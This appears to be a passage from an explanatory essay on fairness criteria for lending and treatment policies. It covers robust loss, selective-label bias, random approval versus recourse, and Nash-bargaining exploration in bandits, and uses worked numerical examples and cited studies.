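$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{dro}}=\sup_{Q:\;D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell],\qquad r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^{2}.$$

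Here $\ell$ is a user's loss, $P$ is the actual distribution of users, $Q$ is a reweighted one, and $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. The service chooses $\alpha$, the fraction of users in the smallest minority it wants to protect. Moving all the weight onto a minority of at least that size multiplies each member's weight by at most $1/\alpha$, and the limit $r$ is large enough to allow this. The worst-case average is therefore at least as high as that group's average loss, so keeping it low keeps the group's average loss low. If $\ell$ is expected regret and $\alpha$ is 1%, the worst-case average is 0.2 for Policy A and 0.003 for Policy B.

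In practice the service picks a cutoff, ignores every user whose loss is below it, and minimises the average squared excess over the cutoff for the rest. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that if the worst-case loss stays low enough, each group keeps enough users to stay above the chosen size in later rounds, though they acknowledge that this condition is hard to check.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on the simulation in which one of two equal groups had almost vanished, and on a text autocomplete system. In the simulation, the robust version kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%. For the autocomplete test, people recruited online retyped tweets written in African-American English or Standard American English with the system's help. Under the robust version, the minority group's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and its retention, based on whether people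 said they would keep using the system, rose from 0.7 to 0.85. The other group's scores fell slightly. The long-run effects were simulated from these answers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether users leave than a live service would provide.

They also warn against using the method for loans or admissions, because the people with the highest losses need not belong to any group that has suffered discrimination. The example has the same problem if the evaluator uses realised decisions instead of expected regret. The worst reweighting of Policy B then puts all the weight on the 150 people who lost the lottery, and B looks as bad as A. Mislabelled or malicious data can also look like a badly treated minority.

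Later work has tried to identify the hidden groups more precisely. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) objects that the robust method focuses almost only on the worst-off group, and describes two alternatives. One trains a second network to give more weight to examples that the model handles badly, assuming that features and labels reveal who is at risk. The other predicts substitute groups and applies ordinary group criteria to them. But *Distributionally Robust Data Join* (2022) cites a proof that even the most accurate possible prediction of group membership can produce a maximally biased estimate of unfairness. It also reports that when groups are known, some algorithms minimise the worst group's loss directly, with proven guarantees.

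### Direct counts

The simplest way to find people who never get a loan is to count them. The result depends on how often they have applied:

| People never accepted | A | B (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| After one application each | 100 | 150 |
| After two | 100 | 2.25 |
| After three | 100 | 0.03 |

A count therefore separates the two policies once people have applied twice, and it needs no utilities, comparator or named groups. It has to include everyone who ever applied, or members of S who give up will drop out. It also doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, and a lender could improve it by giving everyone one worthless loan.

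The number of applications until the first acceptance is useful for similar reasons, but its average is misleading. Under A, nobody in S is ever accepted, so the average over accepted people is 1, which looks better than B's 1.015. The evaluator should instead report how many people are still waiting after a given number of applications.

A third criterion is the fraction of people the policy makes worse off. Compared with approving everyone, A makes 1% of applicants worse off, while B makes all of them worse off by 0.003 in expectation. This criterion ranks A first unless the evaluator sets a minimum loss. If only losses above 0.01 count, the fraction is 1% for A and zero for B, so B ranks first.

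### Whether gains to some can make up for losses to others

So far, ranking B first has counted as success. Someone who thinks the sum is the right measure would disagree. The sum counts a unit of benefit equally whoever receives it. If S and everyone else get equal weight as groups, one member of S counts as much as 99 other applicants, which is hard to defend to those 99.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) defended the utilitarian view against John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Both imagine people choosing rules for society before they know who they will be. Harsanyi's choosers assume they are equally likely to be anyone, and they maximise expected utility. A chooser who could be any of the 10,000 applicants expects 0.198 from A and 0.197 from B, and so chooses A. Rawls gives the choosers no probabilities,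 so they guard against the worst position and choose B. Harsanyi replies that guarding against the worst position leads to absurd decisions.

A utilitarian can still care more about people who have little. If the benefit of money is proportional to the logarithm of the amount, adding up everyone's benefits ranks policies in the same order as the geometric mean of their money. Some disagreements about criteria are therefore about how to measure utility.

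The main objection to the sum is that one person's gains do not make up for another's losses. When A replaces B, each member of S loses 0.197 and everyone else gains 0.003. The gains total 29.7 and the losses 19.7, but none of the gains go to S. The lender's other customers could in principle compensate the members of S in full and still be better off than under B. Without that compensation, the larger total does not give members of S a reason why they should be the ones to lose every time.

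Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two sides disagree because they start from different moral ideals, not because either has made a technical mistake about decision theory. Rawls models autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi models impersonality. If so, no calculation will settle the choice for a lender. But the case for the sum does seem weaker for systematic exclusion than for scattered mistakes, because a person refused under a policy like B will probably share in the gains later, whereas a member of S under Policy A never will.

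### Levelling down and large costs to the majority

Criteria that protect the worst-off group can also lead us to choose bad policies. For example, a hospital could make groups more equal by treating the majority worse without helping anyone, which is called levelling down. Williamson and Menon call a predictor perfectly fair if every subgroup has the same average loss, a definition that a lender can meet by refusing everyone.

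Their objective adds the groups' average loss to $\lambda$ times a measure of how much the losses differ. With regret as the loss and the standard deviation as that measure, Policy A, which refuses only S, scores $0.002+0.0199\lambda$, and refusing everyone scores 0.2. Lower scores are better, so for $\lambda$ above about 10, refusing everyone scores better than Policy A. Averaging regret over the worst-off fraction rules out this mistake, because raising one person's regret never lowers that average.

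The worst per-member regret does not favour levelling down either, but it doesn't rule it out. It is 0.2 both under A and when the lender refuses everyone, so the two policies tie. Siddique and colleagues criticise the worst-off rule for this kind of inefficiency. Keeping a small positive weight on everyone else breaks the tie in favour of A.

A small weight does not remove the other danger, which is large losses for many people in exchange for a tiny gain for a few. Suppose one policy gives each member of S 0.1 and everyone else 0.2, while another gives all applicants 0.101. The second policy is better when judged by the worst-off group's utility. Under it, the 100 members of S gain 0.1 units in total and everyone else loses about 980. The geometric mean, the harmonic mean, the standard Gini weights and the average of the worst-off 10% all rank the first policy higher. A $p$-mean ranks the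 second higher only when $p$ is below about −460.

Weighting groups equally gets this case right but fails a similar one. If the second policy gave S 0.2 and everyone else 0.101, it would score 0.1505, compared with 0.15 for the first policy. The members of S would gain 10 units and the others would still lose about 980. Any criterion that can detect harm to a very small group has to give its members a lot of weight, so an evaluator should also check the total loss across all groups before acting on the result.

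### Matching the criteria to the five checks

For a lender, the most useful combination is probably the number of people never accepted, per-member regret for the groups it can name, and total regret. The count reveals exclusion, per-member regret helps show whether the exclusion is justified, and total regret shows how much a change would lose across everyone. In the table, "yes" means the criterion can still reveal the exclusion of S under the condition at the top of the column.

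| Criterion | S is a very small share | The policy has not run for long | S's share shrinks towards zero | The comparator also refuses S | Refused people stop applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret | No | No | No | No | No |
| Worst per-member regret | Yes | Yes, if S is large enough to measure | Yes | No | Yes, while any members still apply |
| Groups weighted equally, by utility | Yes, if there are few groups | Yes, if S is large enough to measure | Yes, if there are few groups | Yes | Yes, while any members still apply |
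| Geometric mean over persons | Only if S gets almost nothing | Not while early applicants also get nothing | Only if S gets almost nothing | Only if S gets almost nothing | Only while members still apply and get almost nothing |
| Standard Gini weights over persons | No | No | No | Only if S is large enough | No |
| Worst-off fraction, by expected regret | Only if the fraction is small enough | Not while early applicants lose as much | No, for a fixed fraction | No | Only if enough members still apply |
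| Distributionally robust loss | Only above the chosen size | Not while early applicants lose as much | No, for a fixed size | Depends on the loss | Only above the chosen size, but it can reduce departures |
| Number never accepted | Yes | Yes, after two or three applications each | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it includes past applicants |

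## Obtaining outcomes for people the policy turns away

Per-member regret for S depends on the share $q$ of its members who would have repaid. A loan to a member of S is worth $0.5q-0.5(1-q)=q-0.5$ on average, so the regret per refusal is $\max(0,\;q-0.5)$. The running example assumed that $q$ is 0.7, which gives a regret of 0.2. A real lender that has never approved anyone in S has no repayment records from S, so its data are consistent with any $q$ from 0 to 1. From those data, it can conclude only that per-member regret lies between 0 and 0.5.

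Refusing more members of S doesn't narrow this range. Neither does switching to another criterion based on outcomes, because all such criteria depend on $q$. To find out whether the exclusion is justified, the lender needs outcomes from S or an assumption that links S to people whose outcomes it has observed.

### Accuracy measured on the lender's own records

A lender can check how accurate its model is on the loans it has made. A common measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who repays a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaults. AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect scores.

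Chien and colleagues ran simulations to see whether AUC would reveal systematic exclusion. They generated the applicants themselves, so they knew how refused people would have repaid and could compare the AUC on the lender's records with the true AUC on a representative sample. They ran each simulation ten times, with 12 periods per run and 100 new applicants per period. The lender used logistic regression with an approval threshold of 50%. To create the exclusion, they gave 15% of applicants a feature that nobody could change, then removed from the initial training data everyone with that feature who had repaid.

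In the main setting, the lender's model had a measured AUC of 0.795 and a true AUC of 0.671, and the lender approved 0% of the group. A lender that started with representative data approved 58.6% of the group and 33.8% of all applicants, so the excluded people were better risks than average. The second lender's model had a measured AUC of 0.779, so someone choosing between the two models by measured AUC would have picked the one that excluded the group.

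The measured figure is too high because the only records of the group in the initial data are defaults. Low scores for its members look correct on those records, and the lender never makes them a loan that could show that the scores are wrong.

Chien and colleagues found much the same pattern for all four causes of exclusion that they studied:

| Cause of exclusion | Measured AUC, with exclusion | Measured AUC, without | True AUC, with exclusion | True AUC, without |
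|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data lack the group's good borrowers | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.660 | 0.756 |
| Records wrongly list some repayments as defaults | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| The lender changes its approval standard once | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.638 | 0.756 |
| The group's recorded features shift | 0.787 | 0.756 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

Measured AUC rises in three of the four cases when the lender excludes the group, and stays the same in the other. The second row comes from a worked example with a single round of decisions, and the other rows come from simulations.

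In a simulation, about 180 of the 1,200 new applicants belonged to the excluded group, whereas a group the size of S would have had 12. If measured AUC misses the exclusion of 15% of applicants, it is very unlikely to reveal the exclusion of 1%. But how quickly a remedy works for the larger group is a poor guide to how long it would take for S.

In real lending data, the ranking of models can also change when refused applicants are included. Mansouri compared three models by their average loss on the 5% of cases they predicted worst. On LendingClub's issued loans, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults did best, with a loss of 0.661. When Mansouri estimated the loss for all applicants, the same model did worst, with 0.813 compared with 0.733 for the best model. The estimate assumes that refused people would repay like accepted people with similar records, so we can't tell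 from it which model is better, but it does show that the ranking on accepted people is unreliable.

### Predictions in place of missing outcomes

Fairness criteria have the same problem. Equality of opportunity, for example, requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a lender who calculates these shares from accepted people alone will always find equality, because the approval rate among accepted people is 100% in every group.

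An obvious repair is to predict the missing outcomes with a model. Valdrighi and colleagues work out the error this causes. For the difference in repayment rates between groups 1 and 0, they find

$$\tilde\Delta=\Delta+\big(r_1\epsilon_1-r_0\epsilon_0\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference, $\tilde\Delta$ is the difference after the lender fills in the gaps, $r_i$ is the share of group $i$ that the lender refuses, and $\epsilon_i$ is the average prediction minus the average true outcome among those refused. Each group therefore adds a bias equal to its rejection rate times its prediction error.

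The rejection rate for S is 1, so the bias equals the full prediction error. If the lender's model predicts a 42% repayment rate for S, as in the earlier example with faulty records, and the true rate is 70%, the bias is $1\times(0.42-0.70)=-0.28$. S then appears to repay 28 percentage points less often than everyone else, although both groups repay equally often.

The same error makes the lender's decisions look better. Refusing all of S is right for the 30% who would default, but the predicted outcomes make it appear right for 58%. A lender that trains its policy to reduce the gap in accuracy between groups could therefore lower the measured gap by making worse predictions about S.

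For equality of opportunity, the model's error multiplies a group's approval rate instead of adding to it. The lender approves none of S's good borrowers, so S's rate stays at zero whatever the size of the error. The criterion therefore shows that S gets no loans, provided the model predicts that at least some members would repay. But the rate would also be zero if the lender refused everyone in a group where only one person in ten would repay, and that refusal could be correct.

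Valdrighi and colleagues designed a reinforcement learning algorithm, SELLF, that limits both the measured gap and the likely prediction error. It penalises a policy when the people it refuses become too different from those it has accepted, because predictions about refused people are then least reliable. In a lending simulation, an applicant's credit score rose by one after a repayment and fell by one after a default. The true gap in equality of opportunity was 0.38 under a standard algorithm that only maximised reward. Fairness algorithms that measured the gap on accepted people did no better on the whole, with gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. SELLF reduced the gap to 0.03 in the results table (0.05 in the text), about the same as an algorithm that was given every outcome.

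With SELLF, the lender earned much less profit, about 246 units compared with about 625 under the standard algorithm. These figures exclude the 1,000 units that each lender started with, which the reported totals include. In a simulation of bail decisions, SELLF reduced the gap in accuracy from 0.09 to 0.05 with little loss. In a school admissions simulation, it reduced the gap in exam pass rates only from 0.15 to 0.12, and no algorithm reached the target of 0.05.

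SELLF's guarantees require overlap, which means every kind of applicant who might be refused must also have had some chance of acceptance, and S has never had one. A variant that refused everyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance still kept the lending gap at 0.05, so the method can tolerate some violation of overlap. But each algorithm trained for 500,000 simulated steps, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a policy just to train it may not be feasible when decisions have serious consequences.

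### What existing records can establish

Someone who doesn't trust the predictions can ask which conclusions would hold for any plausible values of the missing outcomes. Mansouri limits how much refused people may differ from accepted people with the same recorded features. If the odds of repayment can differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$, and a share $p$ of the accepted people repaid, then the share of refused people who would repay lies between

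$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

With $p=0.6$ and $\Gamma=2$, this gives a range from 43% to 75%. The regret from each refusal is between 0 and 0.25, so refusing these people could still be right. With $p=0.7$, the range is 54% to 82%, and refusing them is wrong at every value in that range.

The evaluator has to choose $\Gamma$ from outside knowledge, and the calculation needs accepted people with the same features to supply $p$. LendingClub had accepted nobody below its minimum score, so Mansouri extended a model of issued loans to applicants below it. A lender could do the same for S, but the result would depend on whether the model's pattern held for people on whom nobody had checked it.

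Differences between loan officers can narrow the range without a choice of $\Gamma$. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives bounds for cases where the assignment of applications to officers is unrelated to whether the applicants would repay. Suppose that, of every 100 applicants of a certain kind, a strict officer approves 40 and 32 repay. The repayment rate for this kind of applicant must then be between 32%, if all 60 refused applicants would default, and 92%, if all 60 would repay. If a lenient officer approves 90 of every 100 similar applicants and 63 repay, the range narrows to 63%–73%. The paper proves that such bounds are as narrow as its assumptions allow. If every officer refuses S, however, the range is still 0% to 100%.

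Sometimes a lender can find a better rule without knowing the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, compare a current rule with every alternative after filling in the missing outcomes in the way most favourable to the current rule. They assume that applicants with missing outcomes would default if the current rule refuses them and repay if it approves them. An alternative that does better under this assumption does better whatever the missing outcomes are. When such alternatives exist, Liu and colleagues construct a single rule that improves accuracy for both of the groups they compare, by at least a guaranteed amount, without widening the gap between the groups' approval rates.

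Suppose loan officers once approved 80 of 100 applicants of some kind, 56 of those 80 repaid, and the current model would refuse all 100. Even if the 20 without loans would all have defaulted, approving everyone is right for 56 people and refusing everyone is right for only 44. The same method finds no error in refusing S, because S has no records. The assumption most favourable to the model is then that every member would default, which makes refusing them all correct. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude such groups by requiring some chance of observing both a repayment and a default for every kind of applicant.

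Mansouri also asks which missing outcomes to recover first. An experiment hid known repayments and then revealed some of them. Choosing the cases expected to narrow the range most removed 61% of the ambiguity by revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, while choosing cases at random removed 16% of the ambiguity. For refused applicants, however, lenders can obtain the outcomes only by making new loans.

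### Why refitting the model may never correct the mistake

A lender's approval rule determines whether it makes those loans without deliberately trying to. A deterministic rule gives everyone with the same features the same decision, such as approving every applicant who scores above a cutoff. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues show how such rules can fail even with unlimited data.

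In one simulation, a new bank knew applicants' credit scores but not how often people with each score repay. It lent to everyone above an initial cutoff, fitted a model to the repayments, and then approved anyone whose estimated chance of repaying was above 70%. Each model had data from a sample of 10,000 scores. When the initial cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, and more data of the same kind would not have helped because the bank had lent only to people with high scores. With lower initial cutoffs, the later decisions could be nearly as good as possible.

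Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a lender can never reach the best rule through repeated updates if the first rule is stricter than the best one and no update approves a kind of applicant that the previous rule refused. This is nearly obvious, so the result's importance depends on how often real updates meet the second condition. Learning methods that change a model only when it makes errors on its training data meet it whenever they reach zero error. Repayment is noisy enough that zero error is unlikely, and a refitted model can start approving new people by chance or because they share features with good borrowers. Still, in most of Chien and colleagues' simulations, the group's approval rate stayed below 0.5% when the lender only refitted the model.

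The solution is what Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, however small. The lender can then estimate how any other policy would have done by weighting each loan by one divided by its chance of approval. For a sample of $n$ applicants, the estimated average value of approving everyone is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\,(y_i-c)}{\pi_0(x_i)},$$

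where $d_i$ is 1 if person $i$ got a loan and 0 otherwise, $y_i$ is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not, $c$ is the break-even repayment rate, and $\pi_0(x_i)$ is the chance of approval for someone with that person's features.

Suppose 2,500 members of S apply, and the lender gives each a 1% chance of approval and ends up approving 25. If 18 repay and 7 default, the loans are worth $18\times0.5-7\times0.5=5.5$ units. Each loan counts 100 times, so the estimate is $550/2{,}500=0.22$ per member, close to the true value of 0.2. If the chances differ between members, the weights also keep those with better chances from counting too much. But a loan that had a 0.1% chance of approval counts 1,000 times, so a few such loans can make the estimate very unstable.

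Kilbertus and colleagues mention approving every $n$th applicant as an alternative to random approval. They also suggest always approving people who seem likely to repay and exploring only among the rest, since randomly refusing a good applicant benefits nobody.

### Random approval and recourse compared

Chien and colleagues tested several ways of getting loans to a group that the lender had excluded. Under random approval, the lender also approves 1% of the applicants its model rejects, chosen with equal probability. A variant favours applicants with low scores, because ordinary changes in the model are least likely to get them a loan. Under recourse, the lender tells each rejected applicant which changes would lead the current model to accept them. For a person with features $x$, the software finds the easiest set of changes $a$ such that the model would accept $x+a$. It considers only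 changes the person could make, which may include saving more money but not becoming younger.

These are the results for the main setting. The last two columns count approvals over the whole simulation, relative to doing nothing:

| Remedy | Approval rate in the excluded group | People still refused at the end | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not reported | 1.0 | 1.0 |
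| Random approval | 14.6% | 447 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Approval weighted towards low scores | 21.3% | 526 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 79 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Recourse plus random approval | 53.0% | 76 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| No exclusion to begin with | 58.6% | not reported | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Refused people reapply in every period and count as applicants each time, which lowers the approval rate. The overall rate was 24.2% with no remedy and 18.6% with random approval, even though random approval can only add loans. The simulations without a remedy probably left out people who reapplied. If so, the gap between 14.6% and 58.6% exaggerates how far random approval falls short.

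Reapplications also made random approval work faster than it would for S. By the end, 447 people were waiting, so a 1% draw approved four or five of them in a single period, and the excluded group was a large part of the pool. Chien and colleagues calculate that if the excluded group were only 1% of refused applicants, the lender would wait an average of 100 periods to make its first loan to a member. This is correct if the lender refuses about 100 people per period. Even then, one loan would not be enough to change the model.

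They conclude that every method recovers from exclusion, meaning that the group's approval rate rises above zero. This is a weak test for random approval, since the random loans alone would raise the rate above zero. The true AUC also rose from 0.671 to 0.738 in the main setting, which is better evidence because it shows that the model learned from those loans.

Chien and colleagues write that the variant favouring low scores approves more of the group than equal chances do in every setting, but their own results contradict this in three of the eight settings. In two of those three, the variant approved 1.2% of the group, about what a 1% draw would produce if the model had learned nothing, while equal chances approved about 12%. They explain that favouring low scores helps when the model badly underestimates the group, and that equal chances work better when the group is close to the cutoff.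 A lender that doesn't know which group its model excludes won't know which case applies, so equal chances seem the safer choice.

### The ethics of random loans

A default on a random loan damages the borrower's credit record, and Chien and colleagues note that borrowers can take the offer as a sign that the lender believes they will be able to repay. Favouring applicants with low scores makes this worse, because the loans then go to the people with the highest predicted risk of default.

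Random approval also treats people with identical applications differently, which is hard to explain to the one who was refused. Whether this is acceptable depends on the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip, and Chien and colleagues say that random treatment in predicting reoffending could violate the right to equal treatment under the US Constitution. In lending, the alternative is a rule that refuses both people every time. Giving each a small chance seems fairer if the loan is likely to help them, but not if it is the kind of payday loan that left borrowers worse off.

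A lender could reduce the harm by making its test loans small and cheap. The lender would then learn how S repays small loans, which may differ from how it repays large ones.

### When recourse works and when it fails

Recourse did better than random approval in the main setting because the changes people made improved their real prospects as well as their scores, raising their probability of repayment by about 22 percentage points on average. Recourse also gives refused people some control over the result. Applicants who were eventually approved reapplied 1.21 times on average with recourse, compared with 3.59 under random approval.

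These figures assume that every refused applicant makes every recommended change before the next period, however difficult. Even then, the lender refused about 20% of the people who had made the changes, because it had refitted the model in the meantime. It can avoid this by guaranteeing acceptance to anyone who makes the changes, but then it has to honour recommendations from a model it may no longer trust.

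The benefits shrink when the model relies on features that don't cause repayment. When none of the model's changeable features caused repayment, changing them raised the probability of repayment by only about 3 points, and the lender refused almost half of the people who made the changes. In Chien and colleagues' "german" setting, recourse lowered the probability of repayment by 32 points and led to approval for only 8.4% of the excluded group, compared with 27.1% under random approval.

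Recourse fails completely if no change applicants can make is large enough to get them approved. In one simulation by Chien and colleagues, people could raise one of their features to at most 1.5, which was enough to outweigh the model's mistaken penalty for belonging to the group. The lender then got repayment data from the group, and the penalty shrank. With a maximum of 1, nobody in the group could reach the cutoff, and the exclusion continued. A lender in that situation could tell every refused applicant how to improve and still exclude the group.

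Some groups may also have to do more than others to get the same decision, and comparing approval rates can miss this. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) compares two groups of loan applicants with similar approval rates. It finds that differences in loan size, debt and interest rates lead to differences in the least effort needed for approval, particularly among people the lender refused.

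A person who follows the advice has different features by the time the lender approves the loan, so the repayment record is evidence about people with the new features. If S consists of people without a credit card and the advice is to get one, the lender learns about applicants with new credit cards but nothing about S. Adding some random approvals fixes this, because a few people get loans without changing anything. In seven of Chien and colleagues' eight settings, the lender approved more of the excluded group by combining advice with random approvals than by using either alone.

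### Approving more of a group on purpose

If the lender already suspects that it is wrongly excluding S, it can approve members of S more often than other refused applicants. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, propose a way to do this while limiting the share of loans that end in default. The lender divides applicants into kinds for which it has plenty of outcomes and kinds for which it has few. It approves people of the first kind with its model, holding their default rate to a level $\alpha_0$ below the overall limit $\alpha$. If this produces $m$ loans, the lender can then make

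$$m\cdot\frac{\alpha-\alpha_0}{1-\alpha}$$

loans to people of the second kind. Even if all of those default, the overall default rate stays at or below $\alpha$.

In the running example, the lender makes 9,900 loans outside S, and 30% of them default. If it can accept a default rate of 31%, the formula gives a limit of 143 test loans, more than enough to approve all 100 members of S. Even if all of them defaulted, the overall rate would be 30.7%, because the small size that makes S easy to overlook in a total also limits the losses from testing it.

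Keswani and colleagues tested their method on census data from about 251,000 Californians, 7% of whom were Black, using an income above \$50,000 as a proxy for repayment. A version that explored groups in proportion to their share of under-observed people, and also limited gaps in approval rates, earned 74,100 units per round. A model trained with a fairness limit but no exploration earned 71,100, and an ideal model trained with every outcome known earned 75,700. Among people with high incomes, the gap between the groups' approval rates was 0.06 with exploration, 0.11 without it and 0.12 for the ideal model.

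The standard error of the method's revenue was about 12,000, so these figures show that exploring need not be very expensive, but not that it pays for itself. The initial data also included people from both groups. The first test loans to a group with no records would be riskier.

Deliberate testing places the risk of default on the group that was already at a disadvantage. In the hospital example, one group bore the burden of experiments that benefited another, but here the results would benefit S, as long as the lender acts on them. The lender must also be able to identify the group by features it can legally use, which probably include a missing credit history but may not include race or gender.

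### How many approvals are enough

Suppose the lender wants evidence that S's repayment rate is above the break-even rate of 50%. If the true rate were exactly 50%, the probability that at least 18 of 25 borrowers repay would be only 2.2%, so 18 repayments would be fairly strong evidence for approving S. If the true rate is 70%, the lender can expect 17 or 18 repayments from 25 borrowers, so it needs about 25 approvals.

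At a 1% rate of random approval, collecting outcomes for S takes a long time. S makes up 1% of applicants and 1% of its members get a loan, so one applicant in 10,000 is a member of S who gets a loan. The lender needs 250,000 applicants to make 25 such loans, and it refuses 2,475 other members of S in the process.

Even 25 approvals would succeed only about half the time, because with a true repayment rate of 70%, there is a 49% chance that fewer than 18 people repay. Raising the chance of success to 80% takes about 50 approvals, or 500,000 applicants. The lender would need far more for a group closer to the break-even rate. If the true rate is 55%, a roughly even chance of success takes about 400 approvals, or four million applicants.

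Random approval also has to include everyone else whom the lender refuses. If there are 400 bad risks in every 10,000 applicants, as in an earlier example, the lender makes 100 loans to them and 25 to S. The 125 loans lose 15 units in total, far less than the 495 units lost by refusing 2,475 members of S. But about 78 of the borrowers default, and most of those who default are people whom the lender was right to refuse.

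If the lender instead approves every member of S who applies, it gets 25 outcomes from the first 2,500 applicants. If members of S repay only 30% of the time, the loans will cost 5 units and 17 or 18 people will default. The next section covers how much regret this kind of exploration adds when the policy must also determine how long to continue it.

A sample of 25 can represent thousands of people only because the lender chose it at random or took everyone who applied. If loan officers had picked the 25 most promising members of S, the lender could learn little about the rest from their repayments. Without any assumption about how the officers chose, the lender would have to assume the worst case, as in Liu and colleagues' method. The lender could then be sure that approving S is right only after approving more than 71% of the group, since 70% of that share is just over half of all members.

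### The worst result among many groups

A lender that doesn't know which group it is wrongly excluding may test many groups and look for the one with the highest per-member regret. As in the earlier example with 1,000 groups, the worst result may be due to luck, so the estimate for that group is usually too high. Suppose the lender refuses 100 groups, each of which repays exactly half the time, so that refusing them costs nothing. It makes 25 test loans in each group. On average, the group with the best record repays almost 19 of its 25 loans, or about 75%. The lender would conclude that refusing this group costs 0.25 per member, which is more than the true figure for S, when the real cost is zero. There is an 89% chance that at least one group reaches the threshold of 18 repaid loans.

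Requiring stronger evidence reduces these false alarms but makes real exclusion harder to find. To keep the chance of any false alarm below about 2.5%, the lender would have to require at least 22 repayments out of 25. A group like S, with a true repayment rate of 70%, would reach that only 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of finding S, the lender would need to make about 110 loans to every group, or 11,000 in all.

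Testing in two stages takes fewer loans. The lender could make 25 loans in each group and continue with any group that repays at least 16. If every group's true repayment rate is one half, 11 or 12 of the 100 groups will pass this stage by luck. The lender then makes about 50 new loans in each group that passed and requires at least 32 repayments. The two stages take roughly 3,100 loans in total and find a group like S about two times in three. The chance that at least one group passes both stages by luck alone is a little under one in four. The lender should estimate a group's repayment rate from the second set of loans only, because luck may have inflated the rate in the first.

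## Learning under a group criterion, and what it costs

A hospital or lender can build a group criterion into the learning policy, so that the policy accounts for each group's losses while it is still exploring. This usually raises total regret. The increase can be tiny, but under one criterion the groups together lose more than if they had never shared their data.

### Dividing exploration by bargaining

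In the hospital example, the policy with the lowest total regret runs all $50\log T$ tests of the new drug on group A, which gains nothing from sharing its results with B. Baek and Farias treat the division of these tests as a bargaining problem. If the groups fail to agree, each learns only from its own patients, and the regret is $10\log T$ for A and $3.33\log T$ for B. A group's gain from an agreement is how far its regret falls below this level.

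The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that only one way of choosing an agreement satisfies four conditions:

- No other possible agreement is better for one group without being worse for another.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- Measuring one group's rewards in different units does not change the agreement.
- Removing options that the groups would not have chosen does not change it either.

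The solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains. If B takes a share $q$ of the tests, A gains $10q\log T$ and B gains $(3.33-30q)\log T$. The product is largest at $q=1/18$, or 5.6%. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing the tests and gives regret in multiples of $\log T$.

| Rule | B's share of tests | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total regret | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
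| Nash bargaining | 5.6% | 9.44 | 1.67 | 11.11 |
| Largest possible smallest gain | 8.3% | 9.17 | 2.50 | 11.67 |
| Lowest regret for the worst group | 25% | 7.50 | 7.50 | 15 |
| Each group learns alone | – | 10 | 3.33 | 13.33 |

Nash bargaining gives each group half of the largest gain it could get without making the other worse off than it would be alone. This halves B's regret compared with learning alone but reduces A's by only 5.6%. Over a million patients, B takes about 38 of the 690 tests. Compared with A doing all the testing, this lowers A's regret by about 8 units and raises B's by 23. Someone who thought it unfair for A to do all the testing may not find this much of an improvement.

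The hospital cannot calculate the shares in advance because they depend on how good the new drug is. Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB (proportionally fair UCB), estimates them as it goes. In each round it does the following:

1. Estimate every action's average reward from all the results so far, and use the estimates to calculate the Nash shares.
2. Give every action an index, as KL-UCB does, and list the actions that have the highest index for at least one group.
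3. When a patient arrives, look for an action on the list that the patient can receive and of which the patient's group has not yet done more than its share. If there is one, choose it.
4. Otherwise, choose the available action with the highest average so far.

Under KL-UCB, a patient in B gets the new drug only when its index is above 0.9. Under PF-UCB, an index above 0.5 is enough if B has not done its share of the exploration, because that index puts the drug on the list for A. Baek and Farias prove that in the long run PF-UCB achieves the largest product of gains among policies whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$.

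They measure the price as the fraction of the saving from shared results that the hospital gives up. Sharing could save $3.33\log T$ in the example, and Nash bargaining saves $2.22\log T$, so the price is one third. For $G$ groups, they prove that the price is at most

$$1-r\,\frac{2\sqrt{G}-1}{G},$$

where $r$ is the smallest of the groups' largest possible gains divided by the biggest of them. With 100 groups and $r=1$, Nash bargaining therefore keeps at least 19% of the saving. Making the smallest gain as large as possible guarantees only a fraction of order $1/G$. If every action is open either to all the groups or to only one, as in the hospital, the price of Nash bargaining is never more than one half.

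Typical prices can be much lower. Baek and Farias generated random problems in which each group had access to each of ten actions with probability one half. The median price was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with 50. When they gave one group access to every action and the others only two each, the median was 33% with three groups and 52% with 50. In their simulation of 3,000 rounds with two groups, total regret was 4.7% higher under PF-UCB than under KL-UCB.

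For warfarin dosing, they calculated the long-run regret of each group from their fitted model, again in multiples of $\log T$:

| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
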